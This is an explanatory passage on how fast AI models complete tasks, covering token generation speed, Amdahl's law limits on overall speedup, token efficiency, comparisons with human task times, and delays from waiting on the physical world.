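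AI chips have run at roughly 1 to 2 GHz since the A100, while the speeds in the earlier table range from 50 to 17,000 tokens a second, so no one could have predicted from clock rates alone which system would be fast. The gap between clock rates and firing rates is good evidence that machines can have much lower latency than brains, but it is almost no help in judging how fast a particular AI is, because that depends on the model's size, the memory, the software and how many people share the chip.

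### From tokens to finished tasks

AI models finish tasks faster when they generate tokens faster, but the speedup for the whole task is smaller. Er tested GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval, a set of professional tasks such as legal briefs and engineering reports. Ultrafast mode finished the work 5.6 times as fast as the standard service, although it generates tokens up to 14 times as fast.

The difference is what one would expect if part of each task doesn't involve writing tokens, such as waiting for a program to run or a web page to load. If a fraction f of the original time speeds up by a factor of k, the whole task speeds up by

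1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

This is Amdahl's law. With k = 14, an overall factor of 5.6 implies f was about 88%. Even if the tokens had taken no time, the remaining 12% would have limited the gain to a factor of 8 or 9.

How long a model takes to write an answer depends as much on the number of tokens as on how fast it produces them. On coding tasks, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, so at the same speed it would spend a third of the time writing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives times, estimated by simulating the delays, for OSWorld 2.0, a test in which the model operates ordinary computer programs. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

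Using fewer tokens doesn't help if the model goes wrong. Keverenge reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol praised their unusual solutions but complained that the models got stuck in loops and gave up on assignments too early. In one case, a software project ran worse after days of attempted improvements. OpenAI replied that some testers had missed changes made just before the launch.

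Few studies have timed people and AI on the same tasks. When OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025, it reported that the tasks took experienced professionals about seven hours on average, and that the best models finished them roughly 100 times faster. That figure counted only the model's running time. When OpenAI included the time a professional would need to check the result and redo failed work, GPT-5 made the job at most about 1.4 times as fast. Models now fail less often, so the second figure should be higher, but checking still takes a person's time.

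An AI that can do a task is sometimes slower at it than people. In 1997, chess programs on home computers could match the best players only if given far more time. This contradicts one reader's claim, made in reply to Erdil, that whenever an AI can do a task at all, it does it far faster than people. There is also a selection effect, since people tend to say that an AI can do a task only once it finishes in a reasonable time. Where AI is faster, the advantage varies enormously by task. Erdil put it at a factor of about 20 for writing text and at least 10¹⁰ for multiplying 32-bit numbers. Judged by multiplication, a pocket calculator thinks faster than any person, which is a good reason not to treat speed as a measure of ability.

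### Waiting for the world

Much useful work also depends on things that a faster chip can't speed up. Cell cultures take time to grow, a robot's arm can move only so fast because it has mass, and a colleague may take days to reply. If 1% of a project's time is spent on such waiting, Amdahl's law limits the speedup from an AI that thinks 10,000 times faster to about 99 times. If half the time is spent waiting, the speedup is at most a factor of two.

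At OpenAI, for example, research staff often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning. With Ultrafast mode, OpenAI expects them to get through several rounds in a working day. That would be a big improvement, but probably smaller than the 14-fold gain in token speed.

The share of time spent waiting isn't fixed, however. A fast thinker can plan each experiment more carefully, run several at once, or replace some with simulations. Mathematics and some kinds of programming involve hardly any waiting, so they should benefit most from faster models.

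Speed matters most in direct competition. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* gives the example of financial trading, where being a nanosecond ahead can win most of the trades. A robot hand with a high-speed camera needs very little intelligence to win every round of rock-paper-scissors, because it sees which shape the opponent's hand is starting to make and responds before the opponent has finished.
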